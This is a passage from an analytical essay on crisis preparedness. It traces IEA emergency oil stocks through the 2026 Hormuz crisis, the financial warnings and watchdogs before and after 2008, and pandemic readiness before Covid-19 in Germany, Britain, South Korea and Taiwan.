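The Iranian revolution cut oil exports in late 1978 and 1979, and the price of crude more than doubled. IEA members had more than 100 days of imports in stock, but the new system did little to calm the market.

Part of the difficulty was that the sharing plan's trigger suited a large, clear loss of supply, and the loss in 1979 was smaller and unevenly spread. Sweden formally asked the agency to act, but the agency took no formal action under the plan. Members agreed instead to reduce their demand for oil by 5%. The official history says that the board acted effectively in the crisis, but also reports that doubts about such measures soon led the agency to drop them.

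The history's figures give another reason for doubt. Members' stocks rose from 113 days of imports in July 1979 to 138 days a year later and 159 the year after that. Some of the increase came from falling imports, which made the same stock last longer. But companies and governments were also buying oil during the shortage to store it, which helped push up the price. The agreement required members to hold stocks but not to use them early.

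In the early 1980s the agency added procedures that let members release oil together in a smaller disruption, without waiting for the 7% trigger. Members used these procedures for their first joint release, in January 1991 during the Gulf War, 16 years after the agency was founded. The original sharing plan had still never come into force when the official history appeared in the mid-1990s. The procedures members used in later crises therefore owed as much to the disappointment of 1979 as to the embargo.

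### The Hormuz crisis

War broke out between Iran and a US-Israeli alliance on 28 February 2026. Exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell to less than a tenth of their previous level. About 20 million barrels a day had passed through it in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade.

The IEA had not forecast this. Its December 2025 *Oil Market Report* (2025) projected a surplus averaging 3.7 million barrels a day through 2026. But stockpiles are useful even if nobody predicts which strait will close or when. IEA members held more than 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stocks, and companies held another 600 million under government orders. According to the IEA's announcement, member governments met on 10 March and unanimously agreed to the 400-million-barrel release the next day, 11 days into the war. In 1973 a smaller group of these countries had reacted in what the agency's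 first director called "almost total disarray".

Member countries pledged unequal amounts of oil. The United States promised 172 million barrels, Japan 80 million, South Korea 22.5 million, Germany 19.5 million and Britain 13.5 million, according to Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026). Members in Asia and Oceania planned to make oil available immediately, and those in Europe and the Americas from the end of March.

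Deliveries then slowed. In July the United States released about half as much oil as in June, and in August more than 100 million barrels of the pledge had still not reached the market. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had also damaged refineries, and by October diesel prices had hit records in many countries. The Oil & Gas Journal, citing the agency's own analysis, reported that most of the oil members had yet to release was crude, which could do little to ease a shortage of refined fuel. On 7 October members agreed to speed up the releases and prioritize diesel (Abnett and Hansen, 2026, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*).

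By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels. They expected the final total to exceed 400 million, because some countries were releasing more than they had promised, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The next planned deliveries included more than 20 million barrels of diesel.

### An ageing reserve with no target

The United States, the largest single contributor, also has the weakest reserve. Its stockpile stood at about 700 million barrels for much of the 2000s and 2010s, and at 413 million in December 2025, before the war. The latest figure is 270.5 million barrels on 27 November 2026 (Jeles, 2026, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*). That is the lowest since 1982, and only 3,000 barrels above the August 1982 low. Analysts expect it to fall to about 240 million.

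It is unclear how much of that is usable. Industry executives say the caverns must stay roughly 20% full to keep working, according to the Washington Examiner's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve hits lowest level since January 1983*. The caverns can hold about 680 million barrels, so the minimum would be around 136 million. But Andy Lipow, an oil analyst whom Jeles cites, thinks the reserve is already approaching its minimum operating level.

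Emergencies account for only part of the decline. GAO's *Energy Security* (2026) shows that between 2017 and 2023 Congress had the Department of Energy sell 119 million barrels to pay for unrelated federal priorities and another 22 million to pay for repairs to the reserve. The department sold a further 180 million in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress then cancelled some later sales, but as of May 2026 it still had 92.6 million barrels scheduled for sale by 2031.

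The equipment is in poor condition too. The department found in 2014 that much of it had reached or passed the end of its 25-year design life. A $1.4 billion renovation was meant to finish by 2024 but will now run into 2028, and the department has dropped one of the four sites from it. The reserve is officially required to be able to release 4.4 million barrels a day for 90 days. The 2022 release ran at about 1 million a day and still needed repeated emergency repairs. The department never formally reviewed what went wrong.

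Nobody has decided how large the reserve should be. The department last completed a long-term review in 2016. In 2018 GAO advised Congress to consider setting a target size, and it still lists that advice as open. The international 90-day stockholding rule no longer sets a minimum, because the United States became a net exporter of petroleum in 2020. The country must still provide just over 40% of any joint release.

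This probably helps explain why the American reserve shrank. A binding requirement gives officials a reason to refuse when a legislature wants to sell the oil, but as imports fell, the requirement stopped protecting the American stock. There is also a reasonable case for a smaller reserve, since a country that produces most of its own oil is less likely to run short. GAO complains that Congress and the department have sold oil without making that case or any other, and without deciding how much they need.

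### What the capacity was worth after 52 years

The release covered roughly a fifth of the lost supply. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), citing the agency's November figures, reports that world oil supply from March to September 2026 averaged 8 million barrels a day below its level a year earlier. Over 214 days, that comes to about 1.7 billion barrels. Members had released 330 million barrels by mid-October.

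Lower consumption did more than the release of stocks. Demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, a total of about 800 million barrels. Some of that drop was due to high prices, a kind of harm the stocks are meant to reduce. These figures are rough because they compare one year with the next, and we can't tell from them how high prices would have gone without the release. By luck, the market also had plenty of oil when the war began.

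The market began to recover in October, when supply exceeded demand for the first time since the start of the war. The agency said this was because Gulf exports had rebounded quickly. The reserves had given the market time to adjust, but the agency still expected to need emergency diesel until refineries recovered.

The IEA met all five tests of serious capacity in March 2026. It had a treaty, a right to data, a permanent staff, a monthly report and a board that could commit its members within days. Under the dating rule, it counts as built before the Hormuz crisis. The American reserve counts as partial, because its funding had not kept up with its repairs.

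The agency also maintained its members' stocks through long quiet periods, including the 16 years before their first joint release. Its design helped because each government had to meet a published stock target, other governments checked whether it did, and no single budget vote could abolish the whole system. But much of the stock was crude oil, which suited the 1973 embargo, and by the autumn of 2026 the most urgent shortage was of diesel.

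## Financial crises: watching for the last crisis, and warning without power to act

Financial regulators, like the governments that stocked crude oil, tend to prepare for the previous crisis. This causes regulators trouble more often, because financial crises are more frequent than oil crises and rarely start in the same place twice. Finance is also a harder test of foresight than oil, because several international bodies already had the job of looking for financial dangers before the 2008 crisis, and a few of their economists had described much of the danger years earlier.

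### A new body after each crisis

In October 1907 a run on New York trust companies, lightly regulated competitors of banks, spread into a national panic. The United States had no central bank, so the banker J. P. Morgan organised the rescue. Congress created the Federal Reserve six years later. Governments have responded to most large financial crises since then by creating new institutions.

| Shock | Body or programme | Agreed or enacted | Months after the shock | First working stage |
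|---|---|---|---|---|
| US panic, October 1907 | Federal Reserve | December 1913 | 74 | Reserve banks opened, November 1914 |
| Herstatt failure, June 1974 | Basel Committee | December 1974 | 6 | First meeting, February 1975 |
| Asian crisis, July 1997 | Financial Stability Forum | February 1999 | 19 | First meeting, April 1999 |
| Asian crisis, July 1997 | Country assessments by the IMF and World Bank | May 1999 | 22 | Pilot assessments |
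| Lehman failure, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board | April 2009 | 7 | First meeting, June 2009 |
| Lehman failure, September 2008 | US Financial Stability Oversight Council | July 2010 | 22 | First meeting, October 2010 |
| Lehman failure, September 2008 | US Office of Financial Research | July 2010 | 22 | First confirmed director, January 2013 |
| Lehman failure, September 2008 | European Systemic Risk Board | November 2010 | 26 | First meeting, January 2011 |

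The last four lags would be about a year longer if we counted from the first market turmoil in mid-2007.

Each new form of financial oversight reflected the crisis before it. German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt during the working day, after it had taken in Deutschmarks but before it had paid out the dollars it owed in New York. Central bankers then set up the Basel Committee to coordinate national supervisors' oversight of international banks. In 1997 investors pulled their money out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and their neighbours. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its members' economies and lends to countries in trouble, then joined the World Bank in offering detailed examinations of countries' financial systems.

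In 2008 governments mostly expanded institutions they already had. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that the Financial Stability Board succeeded the Financial Stability Forum, created in 1999, and argues that crises speed up the use of existing arrangements but rarely create new ones. One of the reforms it describes has an automatic trigger. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

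### The warnings before 2008

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel is a bank for central banks, with a research department. In August 2003, its economic adviser, William White, and his colleague Claudio Borio took their concerns to the central bankers' yearly meeting at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Central banks had beaten inflation, and governments had freed financial markets. Borio and White (2004) argued in *Whither monetary and financial stability* that this combination carried a danger, because a central bank that responds only to near-term inflation can leave interest rates low while borrowing and asset prices push each other up. Nothing then restrains the boom until it collapses. They wanted central banks and bank supervisors to work together against such booms, though they claimed only that their interpretation was reasonable and deserved more study.

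Two years later, at the same meeting, the IMF's chief economist, Raghuram Rajan, argued that the way fund managers are paid gives them a reason to take risks that investors can't see (Rajan 2005, in *The Greenspan Era*). They gain a lot when they beat their rivals and lose less when they fall behind. A manager who sells guarantees against default, for example, collects fees in most years and looks skilful until a borrower defaults. Managers also copy each other, because they are less likely to be fired for losing money if everyone else loses it too. Rajan thought low interest rates made both habits worse.

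Banks were expected to lend when others panicked. But they were keeping the riskiest slices of the loans they packaged and sold, and they relied on being able to trade in the same markets, so in a crisis others might doubt the banks too. Rajan saw a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He suggested that supervisors monitor hedge funds as well as banks, and that managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the assets they managed until a year after leaving.

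Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn replied that morning in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He set out what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", after the Federal Reserve's chairman. It held that private interest and new technology could be trusted to work well in a stable economy. According to *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009), in *Der Spiegel*, central bankers also preferred Greenspan's views to White's.

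The BIS published its annual report in June 2007, weeks before the crisis, and newspapers covered it very differently. The Telegraph, quoted at length in Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007), led with the danger of another 1930s-style slump. The AFP story in The Financial Express, *BIS urges tightening of monetary policy* (2007), opened by describing the world economy as healthy. Both were fair readings of the report, in which the BIS listed inflation, an American slowdown and a disorderly fall in exchange rates among its concerns and acknowledged that it could not calculate how likely they were.

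These warnings were good by the standards of economics because they described how the system could fail. They were less useful to an official who had to decide when to act, which bank to act on or how much to spend.

### Why the IMF looked elsewhere

The IMF had a mandate to monitor every member's economy, a large staff and two major reports a year. Its internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, found in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) that between 2004 and mid-2007 the IMF did not warn the countries at the centre of the crisis about the weaknesses that caused it. It praised America's light-touch regulation and urged other countries to copy it. In 2007 its staff noted that cautious Canadian banks earned less than American ones. In July 2008, two months before Lehman Brothers failed, they told the board that the risk of an extreme financial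 event had eased.

Much of this came from watching for the previous crisis. In 2001, after the crises in Asia and elsewhere, the IMF started its Vulnerability Exercise, a regular check for countries heading towards trouble. It covered only emerging markets, but it did well there. The round using data from September 2007 rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability, although rating a great many countries as vulnerable could produce the same result.

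In 2003 and 2004, some senior staff and board members suggested adding rich countries to the IMF's crisis-warning exercise. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, it isn't entirely clear why the IMF left them out, but some senior staff thought it would be uncomfortable to tell those governments the results. The IMF added them in 2009. When staff ran the new version on data from 2006, it rated the United States, Britain and Iceland at high risk of a crisis in 2007. Staff had designed it knowing which countries the crisis had hit, so this is weak evidence that an earlier version would have worked.

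The IMF also worried about the wrong kind of crisis in rich countries. It expected America's foreign borrowing to end in a flight from the dollar, but when the crisis came, investors bought dollars for safety.

The full country assessments that began in 1999 might have corrected this, but they were voluntary. The IMF repeatedly asked the United States for one between 2004 and 2007, but the American authorities did not agree. The IMF completed its first assessment of the United States in 2010. That September, its board made the assessments compulsory for 25 of the largest financial centres.

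An earlier assessment might not have changed much. British officials did accept a follow-up in February 2006. The IMF's team noted that banks were relying more on market borrowing and that lending to risky home buyers was growing, but it still called the British banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. Nineteen months later, Northern Rock, which depended on market borrowing, suffered a run. In Ireland, a 2006 update described the outlook for the financial system as positive.

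Lack of data was not the main problem either. The evaluators found that staff had ignored or misread figures they already held on credit, debt and risky securities. In April 2008 the IMF estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion, and it needed no extra access to data to do so. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed habits of thought and the way the organisation worked:

- Most staff were macroeconomists who shared the belief that markets would correct themselves, and they deferred to the central banks of rich countries.
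- Departments kept information to themselves. Nearly half of the country economists in one survey seldom or never used the IMF's own financial stability report.
- Several senior staff thought that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional view that turned out wrong.
- Staff censored themselves when they wrote about the IMF's largest shareholders, though they reported no overt American pressure to change their conclusions.

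Rajan's speech met the same obstacles. The IMF posted it on its website but did not change its work programme or main reports in response. The evaluators heard several explanations for this, including rivalry over who should lead on financial questions, and concluded that nobody was clearly responsible for following up.

The evaluators acknowledged that they had the benefit of hindsight, and White sat on the group that advised them. But the IMF's own documents support their main findings, and other reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults over the previous decade.

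The IMF soon shifted its attention to the newest crisis. In 2010 and 2011, as Greece lost the confidence of its lenders, it switched from recommending public spending to recommending smaller deficits in the major advanced economies. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis* traces that advice to a fear that public debt could set off fiscal crises. The fear was reasonable for Greece, but less so for countries that borrowed in a currency they issued.

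### Right about the danger, without power over it

The BIS had the opposite problem, because its economists were watching roughly the right thing but it could not raise interest rates or order a bank to hold more capital. Rajan was speaking in a personal capacity, and the IMF itself could do no more than advise a rich country that wasn't borrowing from it.

These two failures need different remedies. A body that is preparing for the previous crisis needs to look for a wider range of risks and to have people who are free to disagree. More authority would only make its mistakes more damaging, as the IMF's advice to copy American regulation suggests. A body that can warn but not act, like the BIS, needs someone with legal powers who must respond to its warnings.

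Even that might not have been enough before 2008. The Federal Reserve had held the power to restrict abusive mortgage lending since 1994 but didn't issue broad new rules until July 2008. Kohn and Greenspan knew the arguments against their position and didn't accept them. If they had been required to reply, they would probably have said much the same as Kohn did at Jackson Hole. When officials have heard a warning and rejected it, the remedy may be a rule that takes effect without their agreement, which would have to be based on something regulators can measure.

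### How a credit warning works

The best-known candidate is the credit-to-GDP gap, which grew out of research at the BIS. It compares what households and businesses owe with the size of the economy, and then with the country's own trend:

gap = (private credit ÷ GDP × 100) − long-term trend

The trend at each date uses only figures available up to then, so a test on past data does not use later information. If private debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

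Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, uses the gap as a guide for how much extra capital banks should hold. The suggested amount rises linearly from zero at a gap of 2 points to a maximum of 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points, so a gap of 6 points suggests 1.25%. National regulators can depart from the guide, so a wide gap doesn't automatically raise the requirement.

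To test the gap, researchers choose a threshold, record an alarm whenever a country's gap exceeds it, and count the alarm as correct if a banking crisis begins within three years. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more crises. BIS researchers have usually looked for the threshold that catches at least two-thirds of crises with the fewest false alarms relative to correct ones.

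Another test scores an indicator across all possible thresholds. For the gap, the score is the chance that it is higher in a randomly chosen period before a crisis than in a randomly chosen calm one. A score of 1.0 means the indicator forecasts every crisis with no false alarms, and a useful indicator must score above 0.5 (Kauko and Tölö 2020).

Early warning indicators for banking crises have a respectable record. A BIS study, *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (2013), found that counting all lending works better than counting only bank loans. It covered 39 economies and 33 crises since 1970, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. In Britain before 2008, bank lending showed no warning signs, while total credit showed the boom from the early 2000s. The Spanish bank BBVA built its own version of the indicator, and *Excess Credit Mind the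 Gap but which one* (2014) estimates that it would have anticipated 85% to 90% of the crises that started after 2007, though BBVA's economists already knew which crises those were when they built it.

Using an indicator could also amount to watching for the last crisis if researchers had merely fitted it to 2008. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, tested for this using almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that 2008 did not dominate the results. However, they found that the trend, as usually calculated, adjusts much too slowly.

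The credit-to-GDP gap has missed crises and raised false alarms. German households and firms were not borrowing unusually heavily before 2007, but German banks lost money on American mortgages, which a measure of domestic borrowing can't show. China's gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, three times the level at which the Basel guide sets its maximum capital buffer, and no general banking crisis followed within three years. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, report that critics doubt the gap's value as a warning, especially in emerging economies. Giese and co-authors add that its past success does not guarantee future success and suggest using other indicators alongside it.

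False alarms are also common because crises are rare, which better data cannot change. The BIS sample implies that roughly 70 of every 1,000 country-years fall within the three years before a crisis. An indicator that gives an alarm in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others would produce 56 correct alarms and 186 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be right. That may be good enough for asking banks to hold a little more capital, but it would be a poor reason to close one.

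### March 2020 and March 2023

In March 2020 investors frightened by the pandemic sold even US government bonds to raise cash. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of those bonds in about five weeks to keep the market working. A financial watchdog can look for the weaknesses that a pandemic would expose, even if it can't reasonably be expected to predict one.

Banks, the main concern of the reforms after 2008, coped well. The worst strains were in investment funds and bond trading. The new bodies had identified some of these risks beforehand. The Financial Stability Board had surveyed lending outside banks every year since 2011. In 2012, the US oversight council pressed for reform of money market funds, which promise investors easy access to their cash and had suffered a run in 2008. But the council could only make recommendations to the securities regulator, the SEC.

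In 2014 the SEC finally adopted a rule meant to prevent another run like that of 2008. It let some money market funds charge for withdrawals or suspend them once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. This gave investors a reason to withdraw before a fund reached that threshold, and it probably sped up the run of March 2020. In 2023 the SEC removed the link between the threshold and the fees and suspensions because it had encouraged early withdrawals.

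Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and most of their money was above the limit for deposit insurance. Congress had designed that insurance for small savers after the bank runs of the early 1930s.

Both failures contributed to this. The Federal Reserve's 2022 stress tests, in which banks calculate their losses in an imagined crisis, assumed a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero, as in 2008. Instead, rates soon rose at their fastest pace in decades. The tests did not yet cover Silicon Valley Bank, but they show which danger the Federal Reserve had in mind.

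The Federal Reserve's examiners at the bank did better. They had 31 unresolved criticisms on file when it failed, including some about interest rates. Four days before the failure, the head of the federal deposit insurer had warned publicly that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on securities. The examiners had the authority to force changes, but the Federal Reserve's own review found that they had moved too slowly. The gap between warning and response was therefore inside a single institution.

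The credit gap gave no warning of either episode, because American credit was below its trend before both. Neither was the kind of lending bust the gap was designed to predict.

The European Systemic Risk Board has a better claim to foresight. On 22 September 2022 it adopted its first general warning about the whole EU financial system, telling banks and regulators to prepare for severe losses. Turmoil in British government bonds began the next day, and the bank failures followed within six months. But the warning was broad, and the worst trouble came outside the EU.

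### The shrinking Office of Financial Research

Congress created the Office of Financial Research to collect the data that regulators had lacked in 2008. The office supports the oversight council and can demand information from financial firms, by subpoena if necessary. Some of the most important data gaps are now in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. The IMF warned in April 2024 that poor data made the risks there hard to judge. In September 2025 the car lender Tricolor and the parts maker First Brands went bankrupt. Neither bankruptcy caused a wider crisis, but creditors of both began to ask whether the companies had pledged the same assets more than once.

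The office was losing staff by then. Cuts had begun with 40 layoffs in 2018 and a plan to reduce the budget by 25%, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. Feldberg recalls in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that early versions of the July 2025 budget law would have abolished the office. It survived, but CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reports that its workforce halved that year and that managers then told employees to expect a further 30% cut.

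The U.S. Treasury puts the office's staff at the equivalent of 189 full-time employees in 2025 and 72 in 2026. It expects the office's budget to fall from $100.5 million in 2025 to $62 million in 2027. In an earlier budget document, the Treasury described limiting data purchases to what the office needs for its minimum legal duties. Research and analysis faces the steepest cut in the 2027 plan, at 36%. Some of the reduction is in technology and administration, and a smaller office might still do useful work.

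These cuts to the Office of Financial Research don't reduce the federal deficit, because fees on large financial firms pay for the office (Government Executive, 2026). Separate funding like this might have saved the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Treasury still controlled how much the Office of Financial Research could spend. Under the dating rule, the office now counts as partial capacity for the next financial crisis, because it has kept its mandate and its right to data but not its staff.

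## Pandemics: capacity that decays between outbreaks

When Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, governments had more means of detecting and fighting epidemics than ever before. They had built most of these after earlier outbreaks, but several had since lost funding, staff or official attention, as the Office of Financial Research had.

### What existed in December 2019

The oldest parts of this capacity were networks that look for outbreaks outside official channels. In 1994 a group of scientists started ProMED, an email list for reports of unusual illness. No single outbreak prompted it. After plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995, Canada's health department and the World Health Organization (WHO) developed the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which scans the world's news.

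Those outbreaks also led the WHO's members to begin revising the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting disease, which then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The revision made little progress for eight years, until SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003, spurred members to finish it. The new rules, adopted in May 2005, required countries to report any possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it and to build basic detection and response capacities by 2012. By late 2014, only about a third of countries said they had built these capacities.

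H5N1, a bird flu that began killing people in Asia again in 2003, led many governments to write plans for pandemic influenza. Germany published its first in 2005. The Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. In response, the WHO set up an emergency fund, and the World Bank created another that raised money from investors. In 2017 several governments and charities launched CEPI, a coalition that pays for vaccines against epidemic diseases.

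| Capacity | What prompted it | What it lacked in December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| ProMED | Argument | Secure funding, and an official route to decisions |
| Canada's news-scanning network | Plague in 1994, Ebola in 1995 | Freedom to issue alerts |
| International Health Regulations | SARS, after a slow start | A right to inspect, and working capacities in many countries |
| National influenza plans | H5N1 | Coverage of other viruses |
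| World Bank emergency facility | Ebola | A fast trigger |
| CEPI | Ebola | A role beyond vaccines |

Under the dating rule, all of this counts as partial capacity for Covid. Detection worked fairly well. ProMED carried a report from Wuhan on 30 December, and the WHO picked up the news the next day. The Canadian network, which had caught early signs of SARS, had issued no alerts since May 2019, after managers began requiring senior officials' approval. Its analysts noticed the Wuhan cases and put them in a daily bulletin, but the network sent no alert.

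The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The declaration obliged nobody to act, and many governments did little until March. The World Bank's facility released its $196 million only in April, because its trigger required an outbreak to last at least 12 weeks and to kill people in more than one country.

CEPI did much better. It had been paying for vaccines against MERS, a related coronavirus, and by 23 January it was funding three Covid vaccine projects, including Moderna's.

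### Scores that did not predict deaths

On 24 October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a security charity), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. Their researchers answered 140 questions about each country using public information. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

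NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) put the average score at 40.2 and reported that fewer than 5% of countries required yearly tests of their emergency centres. It did not claim that either country was ready. NTI later had to explain the American score. *The U.S. and COVID-19* notes that the country ranked 175th on access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government, weaknesses that a high overall score can hide.

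Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested the index and the voluntary country assessments that the WHO had started after Ebola. Neither was good at predicting how soon a country would find its first case or how many people per million would die by 1 July 2020. If anything, countries with higher scores had more deaths. Age predicted deaths better, with each extra percentage point of people over 65 associated with a death rate about 10% higher.

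That result may reflect where the virus arrived first. Among the larger EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores had higher death rates early in the pandemic, but the link had disappeared by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (Goldschmidt, 2022, in *The Global Health Security Index*). Vaccines were available by then, so the index may have reflected how well a country could distribute them.

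The two largest studies disagree. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for age, income, altitude and other conditions. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust was linked to fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections by about 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%).

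Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found that preparation did go with fewer deaths. They used excess deaths, the number above what a normal year would bring, and adjusted for age with a ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate

A ratio of 2 means that a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had if American death rates had applied to its age structure. After adjustment for income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The United States had the top score on the index but ranked 41st lowest on the ratio among 57 high-income countries.

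The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their main source of excess-death estimates with figures from the WHO or *The Economist*. Only the "risk environment" category, which covers things like effective government, inequality and infrastructure, still had a link. Isaac, Bell and Nuzzo, who co-wrote the study, also appear as staff of the index's makers in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, by Rose, Paterra and colleagues.

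Think Global Health, an online magazine, points out that these scores were not designed to predict deaths. They can still help a health ministry find gaps. But a government that cites a high score as proof of serious capacity is relying on a measure that mostly records what exists on paper. The best-supported part of that measure concerns how well a country is governed.

### Germany described the right kind of virus

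In 2013 the German federal government sent parliament a 2012 analysis of a hypothetical SARS-like pandemic, in its *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (Bundesregierung, 2013). The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work. In the scenario, the "Modi-SARS" virus killed 7.5 million people in Germany over three years, a far worse toll than Covid's. The analysts expected many times more seriously ill patients than hospitals could treat, and a shortage of masks and disinfectant because industry could not meet demand.

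The report classed such a pandemic as an event to expect once in 100 to 1,000 years. It deliberately set no priorities, because deciding which risks to accept was a job for politicians. In 2020, opposition members of parliament asked what the politicians had decided. The German federal government replied that a parliamentary committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it once. The government said it knew of no follow-up by the states, which are responsible for disaster protection, and had no power to check on them. It added that federal ministries had contributed to a new pandemic plan in 2017 and that the report's hypothetical virus differed substantially from SARS-CoV-2.

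The analysis therefore had a mandate, expert staff and a place in a regular series of reports, but no process for turning its findings into decisions. Germany did run short of masks in 2020. It also had plenty of intensive care beds and far fewer deaths per head than Britain that year, so acting on the report was not the only way to be ready.

### Britain prepared for influenza

In October 2016 more than 900 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The government's report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. Officials had completed fewer than half of its 22 recommendations when Covid arrived, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The index used only public information, so Britain's score could not have reflected the report, which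 the government did not publish until October 2020.

Because they focused on influenza, planners assumed that a pandemic virus would spread too quickly to stop, and put little into mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. The 2017 National Risk Register estimated that a new infectious disease other than pandemic influenza would probably kill up to 100 people. Yet in February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise that rehearsed a MERS outbreak, had asked for work on quarantine and on the lessons of South Korea's outbreak the year before.

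Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, presented its first report in July 2024 (*Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report*, 2024). She said the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its 2011 strategy was "outdated" and "untested" (BBC, *What else did Baroness Hallett say?*). Many people had assumed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

Planners had good reason to prepare for influenza, which had caused all four of the pandemics they usually studied, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But they prepared too little for anything else. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. The government held a large exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus.

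### South Korea and Taiwan

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea and visited several clinics before doctors identified it. The government refused for weeks to name the affected hospitals. The virus infected 186 people and killed 38. Parliament then strengthened investigators' powers to trace patients through phone and bank-card records and required the authorities to publish where patients had been. The government also created a fast emergency approval route for new diagnostic tests and raised the rank of the head of the disease control agency.

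On 17 December 2019 the agency rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown pneumonia in a family returning from China. In late January officials asked companies to make tests for the new coronavirus, and they approved the first test on 4 February, when the country had 16 known cases. In the United States, the first official test kits were faulty, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of February.

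Taiwan had 346 cases of SARS in 2003. The next year the government set up a permanent command centre for epidemics, and it later required hospitals to keep stocks of protective equipment. On 31 December 2019 health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Within weeks the authorities had combined health insurance records with travel records, so doctors could see where a patient had travelled. Taiwan is not a member of the WHO, and the index did not score it.

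The table gives official death counts, rounded, for places with and without a large SARS or MERS outbreak.

| Place | Earlier outbreak | Covid deaths per million people by end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | 18 |
| Hong Kong | SARS, 2003 | 20 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | 410 |
| New Zealand | No large outbreak | 5 |
| Australia | No large outbreak | 35 |
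| Germany | No large outbreak | 400 |
| United States | No large outbreak | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | No large outbreak | 1,100 |

Taiwan, South Korea and Hong Kong fit the idea that a painful outbreak builds capacity for the next one, but Canada does not. SARS killed 44 people there, and Canada founded a national public health agency in response, but its Covid-19 death rate in 2020 was close to Germany's. New Zealand and Australia did very well without such an outbreak, so an earlier one was neither necessary nor enough for a good result.

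Geography explains part of this. Taiwan, New Zealand and Australia are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is an island too, though it had much more international travel and its government chose not to close the borders. South Koreans and Taiwanese were also used to wearing masks and tolerated surveillance that other countries might have rejected. Universal health coverage explains less, because Italy and Britain had it as well, as Think Global Health notes. Some people suspect that earlier coronaviruses left people with immunity. Bollyky and colleagues tried to adjust for that, but their only measure was the number of bat species in each country that can carry such viruses.

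South Korea's own record is better evidence. Its geography and habits hardly changed between 2015 and 2020, but its test approvals, tracing powers and openness about infections did, and officials can trace those changes to MERS. The record doesn't show how many lives each change saved. The advantage also shrank over time. By early 2023 South Korea and Taiwan had each reported roughly 700 to 800 Covid deaths per million, compared with more than 3,000 in Britain and the United States. Most deaths in South Korea and Taiwan came after vaccines were available, so part of the benefit of early capacity was time to vaccinate. Hong Kong used that time badly, and many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated in early 2022, when it suffered one of the world's highest death rates.

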